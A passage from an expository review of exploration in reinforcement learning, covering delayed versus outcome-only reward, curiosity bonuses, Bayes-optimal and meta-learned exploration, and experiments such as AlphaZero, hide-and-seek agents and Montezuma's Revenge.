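*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) proves a similar gap in the number of samples needed. Two numbers, n₁ and n₂, set the size of the problem. With extrinsic reward alone, the expected number of samples is at least 2ⁿ¹ − 1. With a bonus for exploring, it is n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2). If n₁ and n₂ are both 20, the expected number is more than a million without the bonus and 840 with it.

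### Is seeking the untried a motive?

The learner with the memory may try new turns only to get reward, rather than out of curiosity, since a turn that has already failed can't open the lock and an untried one might. Researchers have built the same behaviour in several ways, only some of which give the learner anything like a preference for novelty.

One way is *optimism*. The learner assumes that anything it hasn't tried is as good as possible, then picks whatever looks best. In the lock, every untried turn starts with an estimate of 1, and the estimate for a wrong turn drops to 0 as soon as the learner tries it. The learner then follows exactly the 21-attempt strategy, with no reward for novelty. The small hunger penalty that Singh and colleagues discuss has the same effect by accident.

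Another way is to add a bonus to the reward, for example 1/√N for reaching a situation for the Nth time. This rewards novelty, and usually makes the learner do much the same thing. Because the distinction is so thin, Amin and colleagues classify such methods by whether they take extrinsic reward into account. They count a bonus added to extrinsic reward as optimism, and reserve "intrinsically motivated" for exploration that ignores extrinsic reward. They also describe an alternative that needs less computation, in which the learner randomly draws one possible world from those that fit its experience so far and acts as if it were real. The learner then tries new options because they are good in some of the worlds it draws.

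All of these need a way to tell when two situations are the same, which is obvious in the lock. In *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Kayal, Pignatelli and Toni (2025) found that counting visits worked best of four bonuses when an agent saw a simple code for its surroundings, but far less well when it saw images.

The *Bayes-optimal* learner provides the clearest argument that exploration is just maximising reward competently. It starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every way the world might be, and revises those probabilities as it learns. It chooses the plan with the highest expected total reward, including the reward it could gain later by using what each action teaches it. For small problems, such as a row of slot machines with unknown odds, mathematicians can calculate the best plan exactly.

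Suppose each attempt at the lock subtracts 0.01 from the learner's total reward, and the box behind the lock contains a prize worth 1 with probability p and is otherwise empty. Opening the box takes 11 attempts on average, which subtracts 0.11. A learner whose prior puts p at 0.2 should therefore start, and will then work through the untried turns until the box opens, while a learner whose prior puts p at 0.05 should never try the lock.

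Both learners have the same goal and calculate perfectly. Neither values novelty, yet one explores persistently and the other doesn't explore at all, so exploration doesn't require a separate motive. The difference comes entirely from their prior beliefs. The reward can't have produced the explorer's prior, since neither learner has opened the lock yet. That prior must have come from a designer, from evolution, or from earlier experience with other boxes. If it came from experience, reward could have taught the learner to explore, but if it came from evolution, the learner explores because of a built-in belief rather than a built-in desire.

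A belief and a desire of this kind predict different behaviour in some cases. The Bayes-optimal learner stops investigating the box as soon as it is told the box is empty, while a learner with a novelty bonus continues until the bonus wears off. They differ in the same way near the end of life, when a learner has no time left to use what it finds out. An animal that keeps investigating things it already knows to be useless looks more like the learner with the bonus.

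This ideal only partly answers the question, for two reasons. First, nobody can carry out the calculation for anything much larger than a toy problem, so a designer who cares only about extrinsic reward may still add a novelty bonus as the best practical approximation. Second, the Bayes-optimal learner practises only to gain information. It might stack blocks to learn how its hand responds, but once it knew, it would have no reason to repeat the movement. A child has to repeat it many times even when she knows what to do, because her muscles and nerves change slowly. A prior could include how slowly the learner itself improves, but the lock calculation leaves this out.

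### When random behaviour is enough

Most practical systems explore largely at random, and they succeed far more often than the lock would suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues set out to explain this. They analyse a deliberately simple algorithm that settles one action at a time. It tries every possible sequence of the next k actions, follows each sequence with m runs of random behaviour, and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A actions and a task of T steps, this takes

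T² · Aᵏ · m = T² · Aᴴ steps, where H = k + log_A m

H is the *effective horizon* for the best choice of k and m. It replaces the full length T in the exponent, so a long task is still manageable if its H is low.

H depends very little on delay itself. Suppose the lock pays one coin for every right turn before the first mistake. After a right first turn, a learner that continues at random collects about two coins on average, and after a wrong one it collects none. A few attempts are enough to tell the two first turns apart, so H is small. Holding back all the coins until the attempt is over doesn't change the totals, so H stays the same. But if the only prize is for opening the lock, a right first turn followed by random turns earns it once in 524,288 attempts on average, and H is close to 20. So for this algorithm a late reward is no harder to learn from than an early one, provided that partial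 success earns partial reward.

The version with coins also shows that seeking out new situations can slow learning. If every sequence of turns leads to a different situation, 20 turns lead to about a million situations. Methods whose guarantees depend on visiting every situation would need exponentially many steps, while a learner that tries things at random and follows the coins needs very few.

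To see how common the easy cases are, the researchers took 155 short environments from Atari and two other collections of games and puzzles, and used a program to list every situation that could arise in each, up to tens of millions per environment. In 104 of them, a learner can play perfectly by always taking the action that would turn out best if it behaved at random from then on. PPO found a best policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. The worst-case bound for learning to play them is about 10²⁵ steps, but PPO and another standard algorithm, DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million.

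The bound based on H had a correlation of 0.81 with the number of steps PPO needed in the environments it solved, compared with 0.26 for a bound based on the number of situations. In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a 25% chance at each step that the previous action would repeat. They tested a learner that gathers data only through random exploration. It found an optimal policy in 85% of the environments where both PPO and DQN did, and in none of those where both failed.

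This is good evidence about games that last at most 200 steps. The theory does not cover generalising from one situation to similar ones, which is most of what makes a steady hand useful.

Practice also looks like a hard case on this measure. A skill brings reward only if later actions use it, and random actions rarely will. If the behaviour afterwards is random, an hour of stacking blocks would probably lead to no more reward than an hour of sitting still. The comparison changes if the later behaviour is already fairly competent, and the definition of H allows any policy to replace the random one. Laidlaw and his co-authors started PPO on 82 environments with a policy from human data or a similar task, and H partly predicted how much this helped.

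### Learning from the outcome alone

Since 2025, several groups have studied what a system can learn from *outcome-only* reward, a single number given at the end of each attempt. They compare it with *process* reward, which scores every step. The interest comes from language models, because their final answers are easier to check than their reasoning.

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) shows that a system learning from records of past attempts needs no more data when it sees only outcomes than when it sees step-by-step scores, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. This holds if the records cover the relevant situations well enough. The paper's method finds the step scores whose sums best match the recorded totals.

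If a teacher marks a test of 20 true-or-false questions but gives back only the totals, about 20 sufficiently varied papers are enough to work out every answer, because each total gives one equation in the 20 unknowns. None of the papers has to be fully correct. Any one complete set of answers turns up in only one random paper in a million, and earlier analyses suggested that this rarity determined how many papers were needed. Jia and colleagues prove that it is enough for each answer to be common in its own situation.

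The lock doesn't meet that condition. Only one random attempt in 524,288 reaches the last position, so records of random attempts contain almost nothing about it. Outcome-only reward is enough here once someone has collected the right experience, but the theorem doesn't cover how a learner would collect it.

In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study the case where the learner gathers its own data. Their optimistic algorithm considers all the combinations of step rewards and values that roughly fit the totals so far, favours those that predict the most reward, and acts on them. The number of attempts it needs is polynomial in the length of the task and in a quantity called *coverability*, which is low when one well-chosen mixture of experience could cover everywhere that any policy might go. The lock has low coverability, since at each position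 the learner is either still in the attempt or out of it. The theorem therefore implies that the lock is easy for a learner that explores deliberately, which is consistent with the 21 attempts.

They also found that the optimism has to extend to the reward itself. If the learner settles on its best guess about the step rewards before exploring, it can get stuck where it never sees the data that would correct the guess, and it can need infinitely many attempts. The full algorithm takes a lot of computation, so it mainly shows what is possible and is less useful as a practical method.

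In one example, each attempt has only two steps, and the learner knows in advance how each action changes the situation. The reward depends on d unknown quantities. If the learner sees a score for each step, known algorithms need a number of attempts that grows with d², but if it sees only the total, any algorithm needs a number that grows exponentially with d. A reward that is barely delayed can therefore be very hard to learn from because it combines the scores for both steps.

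Results about policy gradients depend mostly on where the learner starts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model that has to produce one correct sequence and gets a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. If the model already produces that sequence with probability α, the number of rewards it needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the model is no better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence, however it was trained before.

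A learner that picks the right turn half the time opens the lock once in a million attempts. One that is right 80% of the time at each position opens it once in 87 attempts, and one that is right 90% of the time opens it once in about 8. A learner with modest skill at each step therefore succeeds often enough for an outcome-only reward to improve it further, but that initial skill has to come from somewhere else. With process rewards, the number of attempts needed no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps, because the learner finds out after each step whether it is still on course.

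A model that starts out well can still get worse at finding the best answer during training. Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the initial model gives the best answer at least once in six attempts. Plain REINFORCE then makes that answer exponentially rare, even though the average reward rises throughout. They use exact gradients, so unlucky sampling isn't the cause. Probability must be moving from the best answer to answers that are decent and common. The learner eventually returns to the best answer, but only after an exponentially long plateau.

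A penalty for straying from the original model does not prevent this, because a penalty strong enough to protect the best answer would also stop the learner from improving much. A strong penalty for straying from a recent version of the model does help if that version is repeatedly updated, so that the learner moves in many small steps. Partial rewards made the lock with coins easy because they led towards the full solution, but here they lead away from it, and a learner that follows them loses the behaviour it most needed to keep.

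*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) contains the result closest to the question of teaching steps that bring no benefit by themselves. In it, a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, receives a starting point and a list of links that form two separate chains. It has to name the end of the chain that the starting point is on. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth can't do this reliably in one step, but it can write down intermediate points first. The reward depends only on the final answer.

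Policy gradient training can provably lead the network to follow the chain link by link, even though nothing rewards it specifically for doing so. Less direct methods, such as wandering back and forth along the right chain until it reached the end, could earn just as much. So a late reward can produce an orderly series of steps, none of which earns anything when the network takes it.

The proof requires the training data to include enough easy examples, ones that start close to the end of their chain. Without them, the network's behaviour is essentially unchanged even after exponentially long training. This resembles the five-situation chain, where the learner found the value of s₅ first and worked backwards. The network succeeds on the easy examples, and what it learns from them also works on longer chains. A child has a similar early success when she picks up a cup before she has ever built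 a tower. The intermediate points differ from practice, though, because each is part of the route to the answer that earns the reward, so the reward is direct even though it comes late.

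## Experiments with and without built-in curiosity

The network that Ran-Milo and colleagues studied learned from late reward only because some of its chains were short. Larger systems have also learned from late reward without a curiosity bonus, and each had some kind of help reaching its first successes.

### An opponent of equal strength

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained AlphaZero on chess, shogi and Go by having it play against itself, so its opponent helped it learn. Its neural network produces a probability for each move and a prediction, v, of the final result. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates 800 continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has tried least. It then picks a move with probability proportional to how often the simulations tried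 it.

When the game ends, training moves every value estimate v from that game towards the actual result, and moves the network's move probabilities towards the proportions that the search produced. AlphaZero therefore has a separate training target for every move, even though it gets only one reward per game.

AlphaZero started from random settings and overtook Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, after four hours of training. The finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. Over the full nine-hour training run, 5,000 specialised processors working in parallel generated 44 million games.

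A game of Go ends with a winner even when both players move at random, so the network has a win and a loss to learn from after its first game, whereas a learner turning at random almost never opens the 20-position lock. AlphaZero's opponent improves along with it, which keeps wins from becoming rare or certain. Early chess games may have been less informative, because chess allows draws and the researchers also scored any game that ran too long as a draw.

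Because AlphaZero had the rules, it could also work out where a move would lead without making it. The researchers added random noise to its move probabilities to keep it exploring, but gave it no extra reward for unfamiliar positions. A reward at the end of the game was still enough to teach it good opening moves, and during training it discovered all 12 of the openings that people play most often.

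But AlphaZero never has to choose between practising and doing something that brings a reward sooner. The training program starts a new game whenever one ends, and every practice game brings its own reward. The researchers also trained a separate copy for each game, as with MuZero, so skill at one game doesn't carry over to another. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, still calls it surprising that one architecture can play chess, shogi and Go.

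### Building shelters before the game begins

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar contest in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Teams of one to three hiders play against one to three seekers. A game lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives any reward. At each later step, the hiders receive +1 if the seekers can see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers receive the opposite. Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, but they receive no reward for doing so.

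At first the seekers learned to chase and the hiders to run. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to push boxes together and lock them to make shelters the seekers could not see into. After another 75 million, the seekers had learned to climb in using ramps. Within 10 million more, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there before building their shelters.

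The researchers expected this to be the last strategy to emerge. But by 380 million games, the seekers had found that they could climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the simulation lets an agent push itself along while holding the box beneath it. The hiders then learned to lock all the boxes before the seekers could use them.

The agents learned to build a shelter during the 96 unrewarded steps, which is a clear case of late reward teaching something with no immediate benefit. As in Go, reward varied from the start, because even agents that wander at random are sometimes in view and sometimes not. Each team's progress then gave the other a slightly harder problem. The agents also needed a lot of experience in each round of learning. When the researchers cut each training batch from 64,000 to 16,000 or less, training never converged.

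The hiders had another advantage over a child with blocks. A box stays where a hider leaves it, so the results of preparing remain in the room, and the value function can take them into account. During training, Baker and colleagues gave the value function information about the whole room, including what the agents could not see. Practice, however, changes only the learner, so the boxes agent's table could not credit it.

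Baker and colleagues also tested whether training on hide-and-seek helped agents with other tasks. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with untrained agents and agents trained on a bonus for rarely visited situations, using five new tasks in the same simulated world. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups on three tasks, but slightly worse than the bonus-trained agents at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight.

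The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder. Delayed reward had already taught the hide-and-seek agents to build shelters in the game, but they learned this task slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, so the skill did not transfer well even to a task that looks much the same. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled with one another for further training to reuse them easily.

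### One distant goal and no reward

Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, used neither an opponent nor a reward. They gave a simulated robot arm a single observation of the finished task, such as a lid resting on a box, a block in the other bin or a peg in a hole. A fourth task was to reach the end of a spiral maze. Random behaviour failed in all 600,000 attempts at each arm task. The agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 attempts with the lid, 9,329 with the block and 15,895 with the peg.

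Long before that, it had learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge objects, then to pick them up. Some of what it did along the way looks like play, such as punching the lid to flip it over and knocking the peg against the box.

The agent represents each combination of a situation and an action as a vector, or list of numbers, and does the same for each situation that might come later. Training makes the vector for a combination match the vectors of situations that followed it more closely, and match those of situations picked at random from the agent's experience less closely. The agent then chooses actions whose vectors best match the goal's vector.

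The method did better than a version that practised on a range of easier goals chosen by people, although Liu and colleagues write that they expected it to explore badly. Until the agent has reached the goal, it has no data about what leads there, so its estimates should be worthless. Standard agents rarely reached the goal, whether they received a reward for success or even a continuous reward for progress.

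Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. They show that the agent acts as if it were rewarded at every step for how closely its situation's vector matches the goal's. At the start, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every situation looks like the goal. The agent then has to learn to tell apart the situations it visits. What their vectors have in common doesn't help with that, so training removes it, and this common part is also what resembles the goal. As a result, only situations the agent hasn't visited still look like the goal. Once the agent reaches the goal, the situations on the way there start to resemble it again, and the agent settles on that route.

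This closely resembles the optimism of a learner that treats every untried turn in the lock as the right one. The proof requires all the vectors to have the same length, which the original method did not, but several experiments support the account. When the researchers gave one patch of a four-room maze the goal's own vector, the agent kept detouring into it, even on runs where it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room. When they replaced the vectors with a plain table of similarity scores, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience.

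An agent can explore even when its goal does not exist. Bastankhah and colleagues gave one agent a random vector that matched no situation as its goal, and it searched all four rooms for it. In an earlier, less successful test, Liu and colleagues gave an agent the goal of reaching an inaccessible point in a maze, and it got stuck on the way, leaving a fair number of places unexplored.

These agents are the best evidence that playful exploration can arise without a curiosity bonus. But they do little to show that it can arise without the agent representing the distant success, because each agent receives the goal as an input and uses it in every choice.

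### Adding a bonus

To build curiosity in, a designer usually adds a second term to the reward:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

The number β sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. One common intrinsic reward is *prediction error*. The agent learns a model that predicts what it will observe next, and its bonus is the size of the model's mistake. Chentanez and colleagues gave their playroom agent this kind of bonus.

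*Random network distillation*, or RND, measures how unfamiliar a situation is. One network has random settings that never change, so it always gives the same arbitrary output for the same situation. A second network learns to copy that output in the situations the agent visits. Its copies are accurate only in the kinds of situations it has been trained on, so its error is used as a bonus for reaching new places.

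*Learning progress* methods reward an agent for improving its predictions. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) develops a version in which a second model estimates how large the agent's prediction error would have been before its latest update. The bonus is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error.

Suppose an agent can watch a door or a television showing static. Its latest update cut its error about the door from 0.8 to 0.4, but its error about the static is still 0.8 because static is unpredictable. A bonus for prediction error gives the agent 0.4 for the door and 0.8 for the static, so it watches the television. A bonus for learning progress gives it about 0.69 for the door and nothing for the static, so it watches the door.

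### Montezuma's Revenge and Minecraft

The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test for such bonuses. The player must climb down ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring any points, and an agent that presses buttons at random rarely gets that far. Hou and colleagues still describe it as a game where most agents with intrinsic rewards score nothing. Their agent began to score within 20 million steps. RND needed 40 to 50 million to reach a similar level, and their version of a third method had scored nothing after 50 million.

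Researchers chose this game because it is hard to explore, so results from it are weak evidence about games in general. Kayal and colleagues cite a comparison by Taiga and colleagues that used a larger set of Atari games to test RND, two other bonuses and a method that adds noise to the network. The results suggested that none of the four did better than taking a random action now and then, which is how the boxes agent explores.

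Go-Explore, a method from 2019, got much further in *Montezuma's Revenge* without a curiosity reward. It keeps a record of the places it has reached, goes back to one of them, and explores from there. Curiosity bonuses can wear off in a place before the agent has followed up what it found, and going back helps with this. The original version went back by restoring a saved copy of the game, which a robot or a child cannot do. It also favoured places it had rarely visited, so it did have a built-in preference for novelty, though in the rule for choosing where to return rather than in the reward.

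Finding a diamond in the building game *Minecraft* is a similar test over a longer stretch of play. DreamerV3, a learning system that its developers described in *Nature* in 2025, found one without human demonstrations or a bonus for curiosity. But it received rewards for each of 11 items along the way, from a log to an iron pickaxe, as well as for the diamond. The result leaves open whether a reward for the diamond alone would have been enough.

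In *Mega-Reward*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 18 Atari games with intrinsic reward only. They hid the score from the agents and used it only to evaluate their play. Agents rewarded for prediction error averaged 145 points in *Breakout* and none in *Venture*, while those using random network distillation (RND) scored 126 and 83. The researchers' own intrinsic reward, for gaining control over more of what is on the screen, led to scores of 225 and 117, but in *KungFuMaster* it led to only 352 points, against 3,042 for prediction error. Curiosity can evidently lead to competent play in a game whose score the agent never sees, but how competent depends on whether the designer's idea of what is interesting suits the game.

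### Skills from curiosity alone

*Is Curiosity All You Need?* (Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes the experiment most like a child playing with blocks. The researchers gave a simulated robot arm some cubes but no task, and rewarded it only for prediction error. Over 100,000 episodes, it learned to push the cubes up the sloping walls of its workspace, lift them, carry them around, balance them on their edges and pick up two at once. A simulated humanoid robot learned to stand on one foot and to sit down without falling over.

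None of these behaviours lasted. Once the arm had lifted a cube often enough to predict what would happen, lifting brought less reward, so it moved on to something else and the new behaviour overwrote the old one. Groth and colleagues therefore saved copies of the arm's behaviour along the way. They gave it the task of lifting the red cube and let it draw on five of these copies, chosen at random. It learned about as fast as an arm with a hand-designed series of rewards, first for reaching the cube, then for moving it, then for lifting it. Copies from the middle of the curious period helped most.

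So behaviour that served no purpose at the time made a later task easier, as people claim play does. But the evidence comes from one task, and the arm had already lifted cubes while exploring. Groth and colleagues also did not test an arm that learned from the lifting reward alone, so the comparison shows that curiosity can replace a designer's hints but not how much either adds. The arm could use its old skills only because the researchers had kept them.

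### When the bonus misleads

An agent with a curiosity bonus may get stuck in front of anything it can't predict, which researchers call the *noisy-TV problem*. Hou and colleagues tested for this with a simulated car on a hill. They divided the possible combinations of position and speed into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In a second version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. The counts are averages over five runs.

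| Bonus | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, counting only features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning progress held up best against noise, so it seems to be a good remedy for distraction. However, its lead over disagreement in the noisy version was smaller than the variation between its own runs, and without noise it explored less than two of the alternatives.

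An agent can also be curious about the wrong things when there is no noise. Baker and colleagues trained agents in the hide-and-seek world on a bonus for rarely visited situations. When the bonus was based only on the boxes' positions, the agents moved them around a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agents moved them much less, because a situation could now be new in so many ways. The researchers had to choose which features the bonus included to get interesting behaviour.

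Bonuses can also change an agent's final behaviour. Researchers who worked on RND noticed that their agents tended to stay close to dangerous objects, because surviving there was rare and therefore novel, and called this "dancing with skulls". In *Minding Motivation*, Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025) studied such effects in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes that give extrinsic reward only when the agent completes the task. They included mazes that an agent can solve without a bonus so that they had normal behaviour to compare with.

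The experiments tested three bonuses, for rarely seen situations, for prediction error and for acting unpredictably. In a small maze with a key and a locked door, eight of ten agents learned the task without a bonus, and all ten learned it with the bonus for rare situations. In a larger version of the maze, no agent learned it without a bonus, and four of ten did with the bonus for rare situations. But in a maze of four connected rooms, all three bonuses lowered the average reward. Agents with the bonus for unpredictability, for example, spent too long searching within rooms and had trouble finding the one with the goal.

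The right value of β also varied widely. For prediction error, the researchers settled on 0.1 in the small key maze and 0.000001 in a maze with a red and a blue door.

A poor choice of β can spoil the result. Suppose an agent can earn about 0.95 by reaching the goal and gets a bonus of β/√N for its Nth visit to a situation. If β is 1 and the agent spends 100 steps among situations it has seen about 100 times each, it collects a total bonus of about 10, so it has little reason to go to the goal. Even when it has seen each situation 10,000 times, those 100 steps still earn about 1. Lowering β to 0.01 would reduce that to about 0.01, which is harmless but may also be too small to send the agent anywhere new.

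One remedy is to adjust the bonuses so that, in theory, they cannot change which behaviour is best. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tried one such method, Generalized Reward Matching, with each of the three bonuses. In the larger key maze, it raised the number of successful agents from four to six. In the maze with the coloured doors, however, the number of successful agents with the bonus for rare situations fell from ten out of ten to seven. The guarantee applies to the best possible behaviour, which agents with limited training may not get close to.

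### What a higher score can show

Eight out of ten agents solved the small key maze without a bonus, so that maze does not require one. No agent solved the larger maze without a bonus, but it might still be solvable without one, because the agents had a limited amount of training. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues suggest that limited training may also explain why their agents did worse there than Kayal and colleagues' agents, which trained for longer.

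Liu and colleagues' agent learned to put a peg in a hole with a robot arm without demonstrations or a curiosity bonus. The standard agents rarely succeeded at the robot arm tasks, even with a reward for progress, but their failures don't show that the tasks require that kind of help.

When a bonus raises the score, part of the improvement is due to the person who set β. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned β by hand for each maze and each bonus, which is in effect a small outer process. The agents without a bonus had no such setting to tune.

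It can also be hard to tell which agents lack curiosity. Liu and colleagues' agent has no term for novelty, but according to Bastankhah and colleagues it acts as if it had an internal reward that drops in places it has already visited. Go-Explore prefers rarely visited places, but this preference is in a part of the program separate from the reward. If agents like these do well without a bonus, that is evidence that a learner doesn't need a separate reward for novelty, though it may still need something that sends it to new places.

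A high score in one game is also weak evidence of general ability. To test that ability, researchers would have to train two groups of agents for the same amount of experience, one with only a late reward and one with a curiosity bonus, and then give both groups tasks that neither had seen. Baker and colleagues came closest with five tasks, although their late-reward agents also had the help of an opponent during training. Those agents did slightly better than the agents trained on a bonus on three tasks and slightly worse on one.

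## Experiments in which agents learn to explore across many tasks

Most of the agents described so far learned a single game or world. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, researchers train an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn a new one. Each task lasts for several *episodes*, or attempts. For example, a maze might keep the same walls and exit for five episodes before the agent moves on to a different maze. The agent remembers its earlier episodes in the current maze and is trained to maximize its total reward over all five. Exploring in the first episode can therefore raise that total by helping the agent reach the exit in the other four.

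Training of this kind can credit an agent for what it has learned, which the boxes agent's table could not do. This is possible because the agent's memory is part of its input, and the total reward that training increases includes the reward for using what the agent has found.

### Why exploring can pay

Suppose an agent has N tries and two options. The known option always gives 0.5. The unknown one gives 1 every time with probability 0.3, and otherwise always gives 0. An agent that sticks to the known option earns 0.5N. An agent that tries the unknown option first, and then keeps to whichever is better, earns on average

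0.3 × N + 0.7 × 0.5(N − 1) = 0.65N − 0.35

Over two tries, exploring earns a total of 0.95 and not exploring earns 1. Over three tries, exploring earns more, 1.6 against 1.5, and over 30 tries it earns 19.15 against 15. The agent's only goal is reward, and the unknown option is the worse bet on any single try, but it is worth trying because the agent can use the result later.

This is a small case of the Bayes-optimal exploration described earlier. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023), meta-training can approximate the Bayes-optimal policy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the best possible settings. Finding those settings is hard.

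### The first versions, from 2016

Two groups introduced the modern form of the method in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. At each step the network received its current observation, its last action and the reward for that action. It kept its internal state between episodes of the same task but not between tasks. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusted the network's weights to increase the total reward per task. After training, the weights stayed fixed, so the agent stored anything it learned about a new task in its internal state.

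Duan and colleagues tested their agent on *bandit* problems, in which an agent chooses among levers with unknown odds of reward. With ten levers and 100 pulls, the agent collected an average reward of 83.5, compared with 82.8 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a method designed to be Bayes-optimal, and 49.9 for random pulling. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, the agent collected 438.9, less than the Gittins method's 463.7. But the same network did as well as the Gittins method when it was trained to imitate that method's choices, which shows that it could carry out the better strategy but had not learned it from reward.

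In small mazes, the agent's successful routes to the target averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it remembered. These figures come from the best of several training runs, and results varied a lot between runs. Searching for the target also earns reward in the first episode, so these results don't show whether an agent will give up reward to learn something.

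Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, tested whether an agent could learn to give up immediate reward for information. In each game, the agent has five pulls on a set of eleven levers. One of the first ten levers gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount reveals which lever gives 5. The eleventh lever gives 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random choice among the other ten, but an agent that pulls it first can get 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten one by one, and staying with the lever that gives 5 if it turns up, would bring in an average total of 11. The agent learned to pull the eleventh lever first and then the lever that gives 5.

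During training, the researchers also gave the agent an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably, which they gradually reduced to zero. The bonus would have kept the agent pulling the informative lever before it had any use for the information. The finished agent explored without a bonus, so its exploration was a learned strategy. But reward from the levers alone may not have been enough for it to find that strategy.

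Such an agent doesn't need to represent much about the later success. In *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) ran several small experiments suggesting that the agent's internal state works as a belief about which task it is facing. The lever agent has to keep track of which lever gives 5. It doesn't need to separately represent that information will be useful, because training has already built the habit of gathering information into its weights.

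### Exploration from a greedy objective

Rentschler and Roberts (2025) make the strongest claim for this approach in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*. They proposed that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if three conditions hold, and the calculation with two options illustrates all three. The task has to recur, because information about the unknown option is useless if a new option replaces it after every try. The agent needs a memory so that it can return to the better option. And training has to give an action credit for reward in later episodes, because on the first try alone the unknown option is worth 0.3 and the known one 0.5.

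They tested this on a bandit with three levers and on Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes to avoid and a goal to reach. Reaching the goal in t steps gave a reward of 1/t. After each episode the task changed with probability 1/n, so each task lasted n episodes on average. The agent was Llama 3.2 3B, a language model from Meta, with a small set of extra weights for the new training. It took in recent actions, observations and rewards, and produced a value for each possible action. It was trained with a neural-network version of Q-learning, the rule that updates the boxes agent's table. On the researchers' scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an agent given the best actions in advance scores 1.

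| Mean block length | Agent, bandit | Thompson sampling, bandit | Agent, Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

At every block length, the agent beat *Thompson sampling*, the method mentioned earlier that acts on one randomly drawn possible world. When a block has only one episode, no method can do better than chance, because there is no second episode in which to use what the first revealed. The near-zero score at that length therefore confirms that exploration has no value in a single episode, but it can't show whether the agent stopped exploring.

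Memory mattered more in Frozen Lake, where episodes are longer, than in the bandit. Cutting it from 1,024 tokens (the units of text the model reads) to 256 lowered the Frozen Lake score from 0.670 to 0.120, and at 64 tokens the score was about zero. In the bandit, the model still scored 0.547 with 64 tokens, and its score collapsed at 32. It scored 0.792 in the bandit with 256 tokens, which was better than with 1,024.

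In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts removed all credit across episodes. The Frozen Lake score fell to 0.408, but they report no appreciable drop in the bandit task. The agent seemed to go on exploring even though it no longer had any incentive to gather information for later.

They explain this as *pseudo-Thompson sampling*. Suppose one lever has paid out 6 times in 10 pulls and another once in 2. A greedy agent always pulls the first. Thompson sampling randomly draws a plausible payout rate for each lever and pulls the one with the higher draw, so it would pull the second about 38% of the time if all rates were equally likely beforehand. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the network's value estimates vary with incidental details of its long and messy input, much as if they were drawn at random from the plausible range. Picking the highest estimate would then amount to Thompson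 sampling. In support, they found that when they ran the agent many times on the same bandit, its choices varied a lot between runs at first and less later.

That pattern has a simpler explanation. Each run started from a different random history of payouts, so even an agent that always pulled the lever with the best record would choose differently from run to run until the records converged. Separating the two explanations would require keeping the payouts the same and changing only details that shouldn't matter. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theory establishing the mechanism.

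A high total reward in a short bandit task is also weak evidence of exploration. Duan and colleagues tested a purely greedy strategy, which with five levers collected 74.8 over 100 pulls, against 74.7 for Thompson sampling, and 6.6 over ten pulls, against 5.7. An agent that receives no credit across episodes may therefore score highly without exploring on purpose.

### What random play supplied

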